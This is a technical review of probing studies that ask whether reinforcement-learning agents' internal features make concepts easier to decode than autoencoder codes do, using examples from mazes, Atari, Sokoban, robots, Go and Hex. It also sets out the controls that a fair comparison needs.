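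An appendix compares the method with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the weighted sum that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin. If the agent's features still did better with this classifier, sparsity would be a less likely explanation. Clay and colleagues present the result only as a chart, without numbers or discussion. The comparison of the two methods is also uneven, because the support vector machine received five images without the concept as well as the five with it.

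Another appendix compares an agent that received the curiosity reward, one that received rewards from the environment, and one that received both. The environment gave 1 for entering a new level or picking up a key, and 0.1 for collecting an orb or passing through a normal door. These results, too, appear only as a chart. The comparison bears directly on the gradient argument. If that argument is right, rewarding an agent for picking up keys should make keys easier to read from its network, as long as the agent reaches the floors where keys appear.

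The most serious gap is the lack of an untrained encoder as a control. The "random" condition uses random binary vectors unrelated to the images, so it can only score at chance. An untrained encoder would have been a much stricter control, as the Atari results show. Without it, we can't tell how much of the agent's score came from learning to act and how much came from the architecture and its starting weights.

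### Trained agents on Atari

Anand and colleagues included an untrained encoder in their appendix. They trained a PPO agent on each of the 22 games for 50 million frames. Each agent used the benchmark's encoder plus one linear layer for the action probabilities and another for the value estimate. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained linear probes on its 256 activations, using frames from the same agent's play.

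The table gives the mean F1 scores and the scores for a selection of games. The variational autoencoder's scores come from a separate table for frames collected in the same way.

| Game | Agent's average game score | Most common value | Random encoder | Variational autoencoder | Agent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
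| Freeway | 33.5 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Private Eye | −10.0 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

The agents' features scored below the random encoder in 20 games, tied with it in Asteroids and beat it only in Tennis. They beat the variational autoencoder only in Tennis and in Freeway, where the autoencoder failed almost completely. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they need thorough investigation across different policies and models.

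More than half of the gap comes from four agents that had not learned to play. Their average game scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Venture and Private Eye were zero or negative. Their features averaged 0.17, against 0.53 for the random encoder. In the other 18 games, the agents' features averaged 0.29 and the random encoder's averaged 0.35.

The score of 0.07 in Montezuma's Revenge is still surprising, because the encoder started with random weights, and random weights score 0.68. Training removed almost everything a linear probe could decode. One possible cause is that when the reward is always zero, the correct value estimate is zero for every frame, and a network can produce that estimate with hidden units that have become permanently inactive. Anand and colleagues do not report how many units were active, so this is a guess.

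Failure to learn can't explain Pong, though. A score of 21 means that the agent won every point, yet its features scored 0.09. To win like this, the agent must use the ball's position in some form, but it may need only the position relative to the paddle. Suppose the hidden layer represents only the offset d = b − p, where b is the ball's height and p is the paddle's height. That is enough to decide whether to move up or down. If b and p vary independently with equal variance, a linear probe that predicts b from d alone gets an R-squared of 0.5. If the agent plays well and keeps the paddle close to the ball, d is a small error that carries almost no information about b, and the R-squared falls towards zero. A better player could therefore have features that score worse on the benchmark, even though a probe could use the same features to predict perfectly whether the ball is above the paddle.

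The benchmark has no such label. For Pong, it labels the ball's two coordinates, the heights of the paddles and the two displayed scores. The scores have little effect on the best move, so an agent has little use for them. Anand and colleagues report the agents' results by game, not by type of variable, so their results don't show whether the agents kept the objects that mattered and lost only the rest.

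Tennis doesn't fit any of these explanations. The agent lost on average, but its features scored 0.66, slightly above the 0.61 of the encoder trained directly on the labels. Full supervision should give close to the best possible result for this design, so at least one of the two scores is probably affected by chance variation between training runs.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in almost everything except the learning algorithm and the size of the code.

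| | Clay and colleagues | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | One 3D maze | 22 Atari games |
| Agent's reward | Curiosity | Game score |
| Concepts | Whether one of six objects is in view | Exact values of variables in the game's memory |
| Labels per concept | 5 images (up to 50 for level doors) | 35,000 frames |
| Readout | Pairs of active units | Linear classifier |
| Autoencoder | Plain | Variational |
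| Untrained encoder as control | No | Yes |
| Agent features against autoencoder | Better for all 6 concepts | Worse in 20 of 22 games |

The most important difference is probably the choice of concepts. The maze agent had to approach doors and orbs to keep finding new rooms, while the Atari labels cover whatever the programmers stored and researchers could identify. By the gradient argument, the agent's network should have an advantage on the first kind of concept but not the second. Nobody chose the concepts to favour either side, but a list of doors, keys and orbs mainly tests what the agent's training encouraged its network to learn.

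The number of labels could have the same effect. Five images are too few to determine 256 weights, so a readout can only find concepts that stand out strongly in the activations. With 35,000 frames, a linear probe can also pick up weak but consistent traces. An encoder that makes a few concepts prominent should therefore do well with five images, while 35,000 frames should suit one that keeps a little information about everything. Clay and colleagues found no sign of the autoencoder catching up at 50 images, but 50 is far fewer than 35,000.

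The maze agent always had a training signal because its curiosity reward changes with almost every view, while the Atari agents that scored no points had almost none. This may explain the collapse in Montezuma's Revenge. But a frequent reward is not enough for an agent to learn better features than the autoencoder, since the agents with high scores in Pong, Boxing and Breakout also had worse features.

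The readout is the easiest difference to remove. Training a linear probe on each of the three maze encoders, with thousands of labels, would show whether the autoencoder's code lacked information about the doors or encoded it in a dense form.

A better test would include concepts that the two kinds of training should treat differently. One is the lighting of each room in Obstacle Tower, which Clay and colleagues did not probe for. Lighting changes a large share of the pixels but does not change which door leads upstairs. If training to act works as the gradient argument suggests, the agent's features should be better for doors and the autoencoder's for lighting. If the agent's features were better for both, that would suggest a general advantage, perhaps from its sparse code, rather than an effect specific to acting.

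### Robot policies that predict their own failures

Recent work on robots uses policy features to warn that an attempt is about to fail. These policies are networks that turn camera images into an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, and produce a new chunk before the old one runs out.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses random network distillation to detect unfamiliar situations. This method trains one network on data from successful attempts to reproduce the outputs of a second network, which has fixed random weights. On unfamiliar input the two outputs differ, and the size of the difference serves as a warning. The paper reports that the method "performed significantly better" on the output of the policy's own image encoder than on raw images, but it gives no numbers.

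Römer and colleagues give two reasons for using the policy encoder's features. The first is the gradient argument again: the encoder was trained together with the policy, so it filters out visual details that don't matter for the task. The second is that the encoder's output is small enough for the detector to learn from little data. In one simulated task, the encoder reduces each observation from 55,296 pixel values to 128 numbers, and the detector had just 50 successful attempts to learn from. The second reason would also apply to an autoencoder's code. A comparison with raw pixels can't show which of the two was responsible, and none of the methods in their main comparison uses a separately trained image encoder. One of them originally used image features from a separate world model, but Römer and colleagues rebuilt it to use the policy's features.

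*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against policy features. It tested vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. One comparison method, *SAFE* (2025), trains a small network on the activations of the model's final layer to predict whether the attempt will fail. *ActProbe*'s own method measures how much each new action chunk disagrees with the previous one where they overlap, and how large the commanded movements are. It also receives the elapsed time and a description of the task, but does not use the activations or the images.

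The table shows how well each method separated failures from successes in the first quarter of an attempt. Each number is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50. For *SAFE*, the table shows the version Huang and colleagues call the strongest overall.

| Model and environment | *SAFE*, familiar tasks | *SAFE*, new tasks | *ActProbe*, familiar tasks | *ActProbe*, new tasks |
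|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 77.3 | 58.9 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 80.9 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 73.8 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 74.2 | 61.5 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa | 73.7 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Mean | 76.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The two detectors performed about equally on the tasks they were trained on. On new tasks, the detector that uses policy features lost almost 12 points, while the other lost about 2. Huang and colleagues explain that policy features mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small probe learns what failure looks like in particular scenes.

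These models did not learn only from acting, so this result is compatible with the idea that training to act filters out the scenery. They start from networks trained on large collections of images and text, which give them detailed information about a scene before they move a robot. Training to act removes little of that information, just as it left the sky in the unused unit of the two-unit network. A small network trained from scratch on rewards, like Clay and colleagues' agent, does not start with this information, so results for one kind of agent may not carry over to the other.

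Researchers can also use policy features to test what affects a robot's actions. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to split a policy's activations into separate features, which they link to the robot's position, movement and surroundings. They then change the features' activity and observe how the robot's actions change. Changing the code of an external image autoencoder would have no effect on the robot, because the policy doesn't use that code.

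Neither Römer and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested an autoencoder on the same camera images, so their results do not show how one would compare, but they suggest it would be at a disadvantage. In Römer and colleagues' tests, a score for uncertainty in the policy's proposed actions had an average accuracy of 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5. A score for how unfamiliar the observations were reached 0.67, and the two combined reached 0.78. Whether an attempt fails depends partly on what the policy is about to do, and two policies can respond differently to the same image.

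## Concepts that depend on the agent and not only on the image

If two agents respond differently to the same image, no code of that image can predict what both will do. The best score an autoencoder could reach therefore depends on whether the current frame, earlier frames, or something inside the agent determines the concept.

### Frame, history and agent

A frame concept, such as whether a door is visible, can be determined from the current frame alone. All six concepts that Clay and colleagues tested in their maze were frame concepts. A history concept, such as whether the agent saw a key two rooms ago or which direction a ball is moving, requires earlier frames. An agent concept depends on something inside the agent, such as its goal, its plan or its estimate of future reward.

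The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, sets a limit for each. Let C be the concept, X the input and Z any features computed from X alone. Then

I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X),

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about C from knowing the other quantity. Processing an input can lose information about a concept but can't create any. Accuracy has a similar limit. The best possible accuracy from X is the average, over inputs, of the probability of the most likely answer, and no function of X can beat it. Suppose the same view of an empty corridor occurs ten times in the test data, and in seven of those cases the agent had seen the key earlier. A predictor that receives only this frame gives the same answer all ten times, so it is right at most seven times.

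A bottleneck code is a function of the frame, so the limit applies to it. The limit also applies to a feedforward agent that receives only the frame, since such an agent has no memory. The agent's features can make a concept easier for a probe to read, but they can't add information that the frame lacks. If they predict a frame concept better than an autoencoder's code does, either the code lost information that the agent's network kept, or the network represents the concept in a form that the probe can read more easily.

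An agent with memory computes its hidden state from the current frame and its previous hidden state, hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). Its features can carry at most I(C; x₁, …, xₜ), the information that all the frames so far contain about the concept C. If the agent also receives a goal g that no frame shows, this limit rises to I(C; x₁, …, xₜ, g).

A single frame is enough to determine some concepts that depend on the agent. For example, once training ends, a feedforward agent's value estimate is a fixed function of the frame. A code that kept everything in the frame would therefore contain the estimate too, although a probe would have to learn the agent's whole value function from labels to predict it. The frame is no longer enough when the data mixes two agents with different weights. If one agent always turns left at a junction, the other always turns right, and both contribute equally to the data,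 the turn can be predicted from the frame alone with at most 50% accuracy.

| Concept | Upper limit for a code of one frame | Upper limit for the agent's features |
|---|---|---|
| A door is in view | 100% | 100% |
| The key was in view earlier | Often below 100% | 100% if the agent has memory |
| The value estimate of one feedforward agent | 100% | 100% |
| A goal the agent received privately | Chance, until its behaviour reveals the goal | 100% |

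Real codes and real networks can fall far below these limits.

### A goal that the frame does not show

For example, an agent might start in the middle of a long corridor with a key at the left end and an exit at the right. Before each episode, a coin toss decides which of the two it should seek, and the agent receives the result as an extra input of 0 or 1. The first frame is the same for both goals, so a probe that predicts the goal from an autoencoder's code of that frame has an expected accuracy of 50%, regardless of the bottleneck's width or the probe's power. A linear probe on the agent's hidden state reaches 100% if a hidden unit carries the extra input.

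The 100% would be weak evidence of learning, because the researcher gave the network the goal as an input, and an untrained network might pass it to the hidden layer just as well.

Suppose the agent then starts to move, and each step takes it towards its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. A step to the left multiplies the odds that it is seeking the key by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a step to the right divides them by 4. An observer who picks the likelier goal is right 80% of the time after one step, 90% after three, 94% after five and 98% after ten.

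A code of the latest frame is enough if it keeps the agent's position, so the observer doesn't need to remember the steps. Because the agent always starts in the middle, its position shows how many more steps it has taken one way than the other, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. If the starting point varies, the probe also needs a code of the first frame. If the key and the exit are both to the left, the agent's movement doesn't distinguish between them until the two paths separate.

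The size of the agent's advantage therefore depends on when the researcher takes the test frames. With the same agent and autoencoder, the gap would be 50 percentage points if the researcher tested only on first frames, and 2 points if they tested after ten steps.

### Recognising goals from a sequence of codes

Autoencoder codes can reveal a goal in practice. *LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space* (Amado, Aires and colleagues, 2018) used pictures of six puzzles: three versions of the sliding 8-puzzle, two of Lights Out (a grid of lights in which pressing one also switches its neighbours) and the Tower of Hanoi. For each puzzle, an autoencoder reduced every picture to 36 binary values. That is more than enough, since the 8-puzzle's 362,880 arrangements need fewer than 19 bits.

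A planning program produced solutions, each of which became a sequence of codes. A recurrent network then used each sequence to predict the 36-bit code of the goal, which the autoencoder's decoder could turn back into a picture. Amado and colleagues also tested how well the network recognised the goal after they removed some of the states from each sequence. It identified between 17% and 83% of the goals, depending on the puzzle, when a tenth of the states were left, and every goal in all six puzzles when half were left.

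So a probe doesn't always need access to the agent's network to predict an agent concept. But the test was small, with six problems for most puzzles, so one mistake changes a score by 17 percentage points. Scores for two puzzles were lower when the complete solution was visible than when only half of it was. In one version of Lights Out, the network identified five of the six goals from a single image. One image contains little evidence of movement, so the training data may have made some goals easy to guess. Comparing the network's score with the score from always guessing the most common goal would have helped to check this.

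Every goal in that test had also appeared in training, although the solutions had not. The network had learned to pick among familiar goals rather than work out where a sequence of moves was leading, so on goals absent from training, it got 0 of 30 problems right in each of the five puzzles tested.

Amado and colleagues also replaced each distinct code with a number labeling the state, and the recurrent network learned its own representation of each label, so the codes only had to differ between states. The result shows that the sequence contained information about the goal, but not whether a linear probe could have read the goal from the codes themselves. The planner also headed for its goals more directly than a half-trained agent would, which makes them easier to recognize.

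### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The planner had no hidden layers to probe, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes probes inside a trained agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The boards are 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets. The agent receives each board as symbols instead of a picture, with seven numbers per square indicating whether it holds a wall, a box, an empty target and so on. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with a memory, called its cell state, of 32 activations per square. The network updates all three layers three times before each move. The trained agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

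The researchers probed for two concepts on every square:

- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The researchers obtained the labels by letting the agent finish each level and then recording what it had done. A square's label can change after every move because it refers to the next visit to that square. The paper formally defines such a concept as a function of the square, the current board, the earlier boards and the agent's weights. An agent with different weights might push the same box differently, so the researchers collected new labels and trained new probes for each stage of training they examined.

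The smallest linear probe predicts a square's label from the 32 activations at that square, using 160 weights. A larger one uses the activations of the surrounding 3 by 3 block. As a standard control, the researchers trained raw-observation probes on the symbols for the same squares. The table shows macro F1, the average of the paper's F1 scores for the five possible labels.

| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
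|---|---|---|
| One square, raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square, cell state of layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square, cell state of layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square, cell state of layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 3 by 3 squares, raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 by 3 squares, cell state of layer 1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 3 by 3 squares, cell state of layer 2 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 by 3 squares, cell state of layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

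The gap is large, but the one-square comparison overstates it. A square has seven possible contents, so a probe on its raw symbols can give at most seven different answers and has no information about neighboring squares, such as whether one holds a box. The 32 activations for the same square can contain information from the whole board, because the network passes information between squares. The researchers also tried blocks of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 squares. The extra squares improved the raw-board probes' scores much more than the cell-state probes' scores, though the paper gives these scores only in a chart.

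### Where the plan comes from

Sokoban has no randomness, and the trained agent always takes the action its network rates highest. Before the first move, its memory holds nothing from earlier in the level. The starting board and the fixed weights therefore determine everything the agent will do, apart from a slightly random time limit. In Shannon's sense, the board already contains all the information about the agent's plan, so the agent's features can't add any. The features are still useful because the network has already computed much of the puzzle's solution, which a linear probe on the board can't do.

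To separate the effect of the agent's computation from that of new information, the researchers held the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, which gave its network 15 extra updates. Because the board didn't change, a probe on a code of the board would have scored the same throughout. But probes on the agent's final layer predicted its later behaviour better as the updates went on.

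The researchers also trained an agent without memory, a feedforward network of 24 blocks. One-square probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth, before both declined. Because every layer is a function of the current board, the improvement must come from moving and transforming information that was already on the board. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

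Some facts about the agent's future are hard to read even from its own features. When the researchers tried to predict the agent's action at each step from one to ten moves ahead, probes on a layer's entire cell state did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't plan by listing its moves in order. The future moves follow from the board, but the network doesn't make them accessible in that form.

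A concept that works in one game may also need changing for another. In Mini PacMan, a simplified maze game with ghosts, the researchers found little sign of agent approach direction. After some experimentation, they had more success with a version limited to the next 16 moves. They suspect this concept merely correlates with whatever concepts the agent uses to plan, because the agent often seemed to plan a path to a particular pill or ghost, however far away it was.

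### Changing the plan

Predicting a plan doesn't show that the agent uses it. To test this, the researchers added a probe's weights to the agent's activations while it played. If g is the vector of 32 activations at a square and w is the probe's weight vector for a label such as "left", the intervention is

g′ = g + w,

which raises the probe's score for "left" at that square. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short one. They then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one.

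| Layer | Agent took the long route | Same, random vectors | Agent pushed the box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the probes' vectors, but on average they worked much less often, although their success varied widely from one vector to the next. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the directions that the probes found, which probe scores alone could not have shown. The scores also didn't identify the best layer for interventions. One-square probes predicted box pushes most accurately from layer 2, but interventions on box pushes worked best in layer 3.

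### What a raw-board baseline leaves open

The researchers compared the agent's features with its raw input, not with an autoencoder. An autoencoder's code may make the agent's plan easier to predict with a linear probe than the raw board does. For instance, the encoder might have a unit that is active only when a box stands next to a wall, which no weighted sum of the raw symbols can reproduce. An autoencoder could therefore score higher than the 0.52 that a linear probe reached on raw 3 by 3 blocks.

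An autoencoder would probably still score well below the agent, because copying a board doesn't require solving it, but the paper doesn't test this. Its results show that the plan is more accessible in the agent's network than in the input, but not how much of that gain an autoencoder would also provide.

The researchers repeated the one-square probes after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of the agent's training, and the scores rose mostly near the start. The architecture stayed the same, so it can't explain the rise. But the labels changed along with the weights, and the agent's erratic early moves may be harder to predict from any features.

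### Language models and hidden opponents

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) makes a similar comparison with language models that play games against an opponent. In the simplest game, both players choose A or B in each round, and a payoff table determines their points. The model receives the rules and the past rounds as text. Its activations are a function of that text, so they can't contain more information about the opponent than the text does.

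The researchers trained linear probes on activations from intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 70B, and linear predictors of the same type on the observable facts in the prompt. The predictors trained on observable facts came close to the probes for only one concept, the probability that the opponent plays each action. They stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the game's Nash equilibrium (strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone).

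The arithmetic explains the difference. The share of past rounds in which the opponent chose A is a good estimate of its strategy, and a weighted sum can compute something close to it. The equilibrium is a ratio. In a zero-sum game where the player receives a or b for choosing A and c or d for choosing B, depending on the opponent's choice, a mixed equilibrium has the player choose A with probability

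(d − c) / (a − b − c + d).

One of the paper's sample games has payoffs of 3.7, 9.1, 8.5 and 4.2, which gives 0.44. No weighted sum of the four payoffs gives the right answer for every such game.

Identifying the opponent's type requires comparing its actions with the probabilities stated in the prompt. In one prompt, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Frequent A's then point to the second type, but they would point to the first if the probabilities were swapped. The model's network appears to have done part of these calculations by the time it chooses an action. As with Sokoban, the baseline shows that the activations are more than a copy of the input, but it doesn't show how an autoencoder's code would perform.

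The model used this information poorly in its play. In about 95% of the matrix games, it would have earned more by responding optimally to the strategy the probe decoded. When Sobotka and colleagues added the probes' weights to the activations in these games, the models' choices moved closer to the intended ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For one model playing poker, the effect was about at chance. A concept can thus be much more accessible in an agent's features than in its input and still have a limited effect on its actions, unlike the plans in the Sokoban agent.

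### A search for value that found the ball

A probe can also find a frame concept when the researcher is looking for an agent concept. In the exploratory project *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to locate a Pong agent's value estimate without labels. The agent had separate networks for choosing actions and estimating value.

The method adapts contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs of inputs whose outputs should be related in a known way. Each pair showed the same moment of a two-player game from the two players' viewpoints. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a value of 0.4 for one player means −0.4 for the other. One term of the training loss penalised the probe when its two outputs did not sum to 0, and a second term penalised it for outputting 0 for both.

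Other concepts besides value meet these conditions. For example, a probe that outputs 1 when the ball is in the opponent's half and −1 when it is in the player's own half also gives opposite outputs for the two viewpoints and never outputs 0. In some layers, the probe learned which side the ball was on or which side it was approaching. It learned value only in the late layers of the value network, which is unsurprising because that network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer. In the network that chooses actions, only probes trained with the value network's outputs as labels could detect value.

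Dumas and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have learned a true value function. Its estimates stayed nearly even until the ball had passed a player, so for most of the game a probe had little variation in value to detect, while the ball kept changing sides. The researchers report no numerical scores and had not properly tested a correction that might have removed the ball's influence.

Labels don't fully solve this problem. If an agent's value estimates are higher when the ball is in the opponent's half, a supervised probe for value can do fairly well by using only the ball's position. An autoencoder trained on the same frames would help detect this. If a probe predicts the value estimates equally well from the autoencoder's code, the probe's accuracy on the action network is no evidence that training to act made value more accessible in that network.

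## What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a linear probe detects doors with 90% accuracy from an agent's features and 80% from an autoencoder's code. The gap might suggest three conclusions, which need different evidence: that information about doors is more accessible in the agent's network, that the agent's training made it so, or that the agent uses this information to choose its actions.

- To show that doors are more accessible, researchers have to rule out other differences between the two measurements, such as a larger layer or a better-tuned probe.
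- To credit the agent's training, they also need the score of the same network before training. If an untrained copy reaches 90% too, training added nothing that the probe can measure.
- To show that the agent uses the information, they have to change it inside the network and check that the actions change accordingly, as the Sokoban researchers did.

### The controls

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
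|---|---|
| Same architecture and code size | Training to act improved the features, although the agent's layer was simply larger |
| Same frames | Reconstruction loses keys, although the autoencoder never received an image of a key |
| Same history | The agent learned about motion, although only the agent received several frames at once |
| Same probe and tuning | The agent's features are better, although the probe's settings happened to suit them |
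| Several label budgets | The autoencoder's code lacks the concept, although the probe only needed more labels |
| Several training runs | Agents learn the concept, although only one lucky agent did |
| Random encoder | Training produced the concept, although the architecture alone gives the same score |
| Raw-observation probe | The network computed the concept, although the probe can read it from the pixels |
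| Supervised encoder | The features are poor, although the labels are too noisy for any features to score well |
| Control task | The features encode the concept, although the probe memorised the answers |

Layer size affects probe scores even in untrained networks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, computed 256 random cosine functions of pairs of numbers, passed the results through a network with random weights, and fitted a linear probe to recover the original pair. The R-squared rose with the network's width and was close to 1 at about 100 units. Game frames are far more complicated than pairs of numbers, but comparing a 512-unit agent layer with a 256-unit autoencoder code would still give the agent an advantage.

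The effect of history can be larger still. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied systems that learn to predict how CartPole, a simulated pole on a moving cart, responds to actions. When two of these systems received three frames at a time, nonlinear probes for the cart's and pole's velocities had 10% to 11% of the error of a control with shuffled targets. With one frame, the error was about 130% of the control's.

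*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) compares two networks that play Go, using probes that predict which Go terms a human commentator would use about a position. The term "ko", for a repeating capture, was easier to predict from the network trained by reinforcement learning than from the one trained to imitate recorded games (0.86 against 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5). But only the reinforcement learning network received earlier positions, and Tomlin and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the difference.

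Different features also suit different probe settings. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot policies, describes scaling the features from each source, then choosing the probe's penalty on large weights by cross-validation from the same fixed list. The autoencoder needs tuning as careful as the agent's. A researcher who tries twenty versions of the agent and only one autoencoder may compare a good agent with a code that leaves out the ball because its information penalty was badly chosen.

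Comparing features using only one number of labelled frames can be misleading, because their ranking can change with more labels. With 20 labelled frames, an agent's features might score 0.80 and an autoencoder's code 0.60, but with 20,000, the agent's features might score 0.90 and the code 0.93. The agent's features would then make the concept easier to learn from a few examples, but the code would contain at least as much usable information about it.

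Comparing one trained agent with one trained autoencoder is unreliable because scores vary between training runs. Suppose three agents score 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80, and three autoencoders score 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. The averages are almost equal, but a researcher who trained one of each could find a gap of up to 0.14 in the agent's favour or 0.12 in the autoencoder's. Testing the same two networks on more frames doesn't solve this problem.

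### Untrained, raw and supervised references

In the Atari benchmark, a random encoder matched the variational autoencoder on average. Training did matter in Go, where Tomlin and colleagues found that Go terms were significantly easier to predict from the imitation network than from a random network with the same architecture.

An equal score for a random encoder does not prove that training changed nothing. Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the probe in reverse, predicting the features f from the concepts c. The reverse R-squared is

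1 − E‖f − Wc − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where W and μ are the fitted weights and constants. It measures how much of the variation in the features the concepts account for. In networks 1,024 units wide, ordinary probes scored about 1 with or without training, but the reverse score was about 0.2 for random networks, 0.78 for trained ones, and 0.99 for networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Training had made the two numbers the main thing that the features encoded. A low reverse score is harder to interpret, because it can also arise when a network encodes a concept accurately along a curve.

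Raw-observation probes show what a probe can do without any network. For concepts that change over time, researchers also need baselines that use other simple inputs. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, the probes predict a value related to a robot's success, and separate baselines use only the task's identity, the progress made or the time left. If time alone predicts the value, the policy's features may score well only because they encode time.

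The supervised encoder shows how much of a shortfall comes from the labels. In Tomlin and colleagues' study, probes on the two networks averaged 0.96 and 0.98 for patterns that a program detected on the board, but only 0.68 and 0.70 for the commentators' terms. Commentators often don't mention obvious patterns, so even perfect features could not reliably predict their words. An encoder trained directly on the comments would estimate the best possible score.

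In *Representation Matters*, Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2020) set similar limits when they tested image codes as inputs for agents that control a robot arm. Agents trained directly on pixels gave the lower limit, and agents that received the simulator's exact state gave the upper one. Agents that used a variational autoencoder's code often came close to the upper limit. This test measures how useful a code is for acting, so it complements probe scores but can't replace them.

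### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's score comes from memorising. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the features of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The only way to learn such labels is to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as

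accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

This control works because words recur, but whole frames rarely do. If a researcher shuffles labels among frames at random, no probe can predict the labels of new frames, however well it memorises, so the control measures only chance accuracy. To measure memorising, the random labels must depend on something that recurs, such as the ball's column. The researcher could toss a coin to label each of the 84 columns, and a probe would then have to memorise 84 arbitrary labels to predict those of new frames.

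Shuffling is still useful for numerical concepts. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times and reports 1 minus the ratio of the error on the real targets to the average error on the shuffled ones. If a probe's average error for the ball's column is 4 with the real targets and 21 with shuffled ones, the score is 1 − 4/21, or 0.81.

Shuffling can also test whether a probe relies on timing. "The agent has already seen a key" becomes more likely as an episode goes on, so a probe could predict it from features that encode elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control for a similar problem in language models, where the right label depended partly on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main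 probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, so they relied on more than position. A researcher studying a game could shuffle labels only among frames from the same moment in different episodes.

### Selectivity in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) applied selectivity to an AlphaZero agent, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The agent plays Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One of the paper's nine concepts was the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

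1. They built 2,500 boards for each concept. On boards without the concept, they scattered the pieces that would have formed it, so that the number of pieces gave nothing away.
2. They ran the boards through the network and trained a linear probe on each layer to detect the concept.
3. They rearranged the cells of the boards at random in a consistent way and ran these scrambled boards through the network.
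4. They trained new probes to predict the original labels from the scrambled boards, and subtracted these probes' accuracy from that of the first ones.

The control scrambled the boards but kept their labels. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex, so the control measures how well a probe can do without what the network learned about the game.

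Selectivity was high for concepts that could win the game immediately and slightly lower for those that mattered only later. Two concepts from sequences of moves called ladders had low selectivity because probes detected them easily. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because the patterns occur along the edges of the board and so have fewer possible arrangements. A probe that scores 98% on real boards and 93% on scrambled ones has a selectivity of 5 points, but the network may still represent the concept well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

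Selectivity also depends on how much detail the features keep. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because each word is easier to identify from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probing method favoured by other tests reached 74% on a control task, and it questions the assumption that features contain nothing that helps with random labels.

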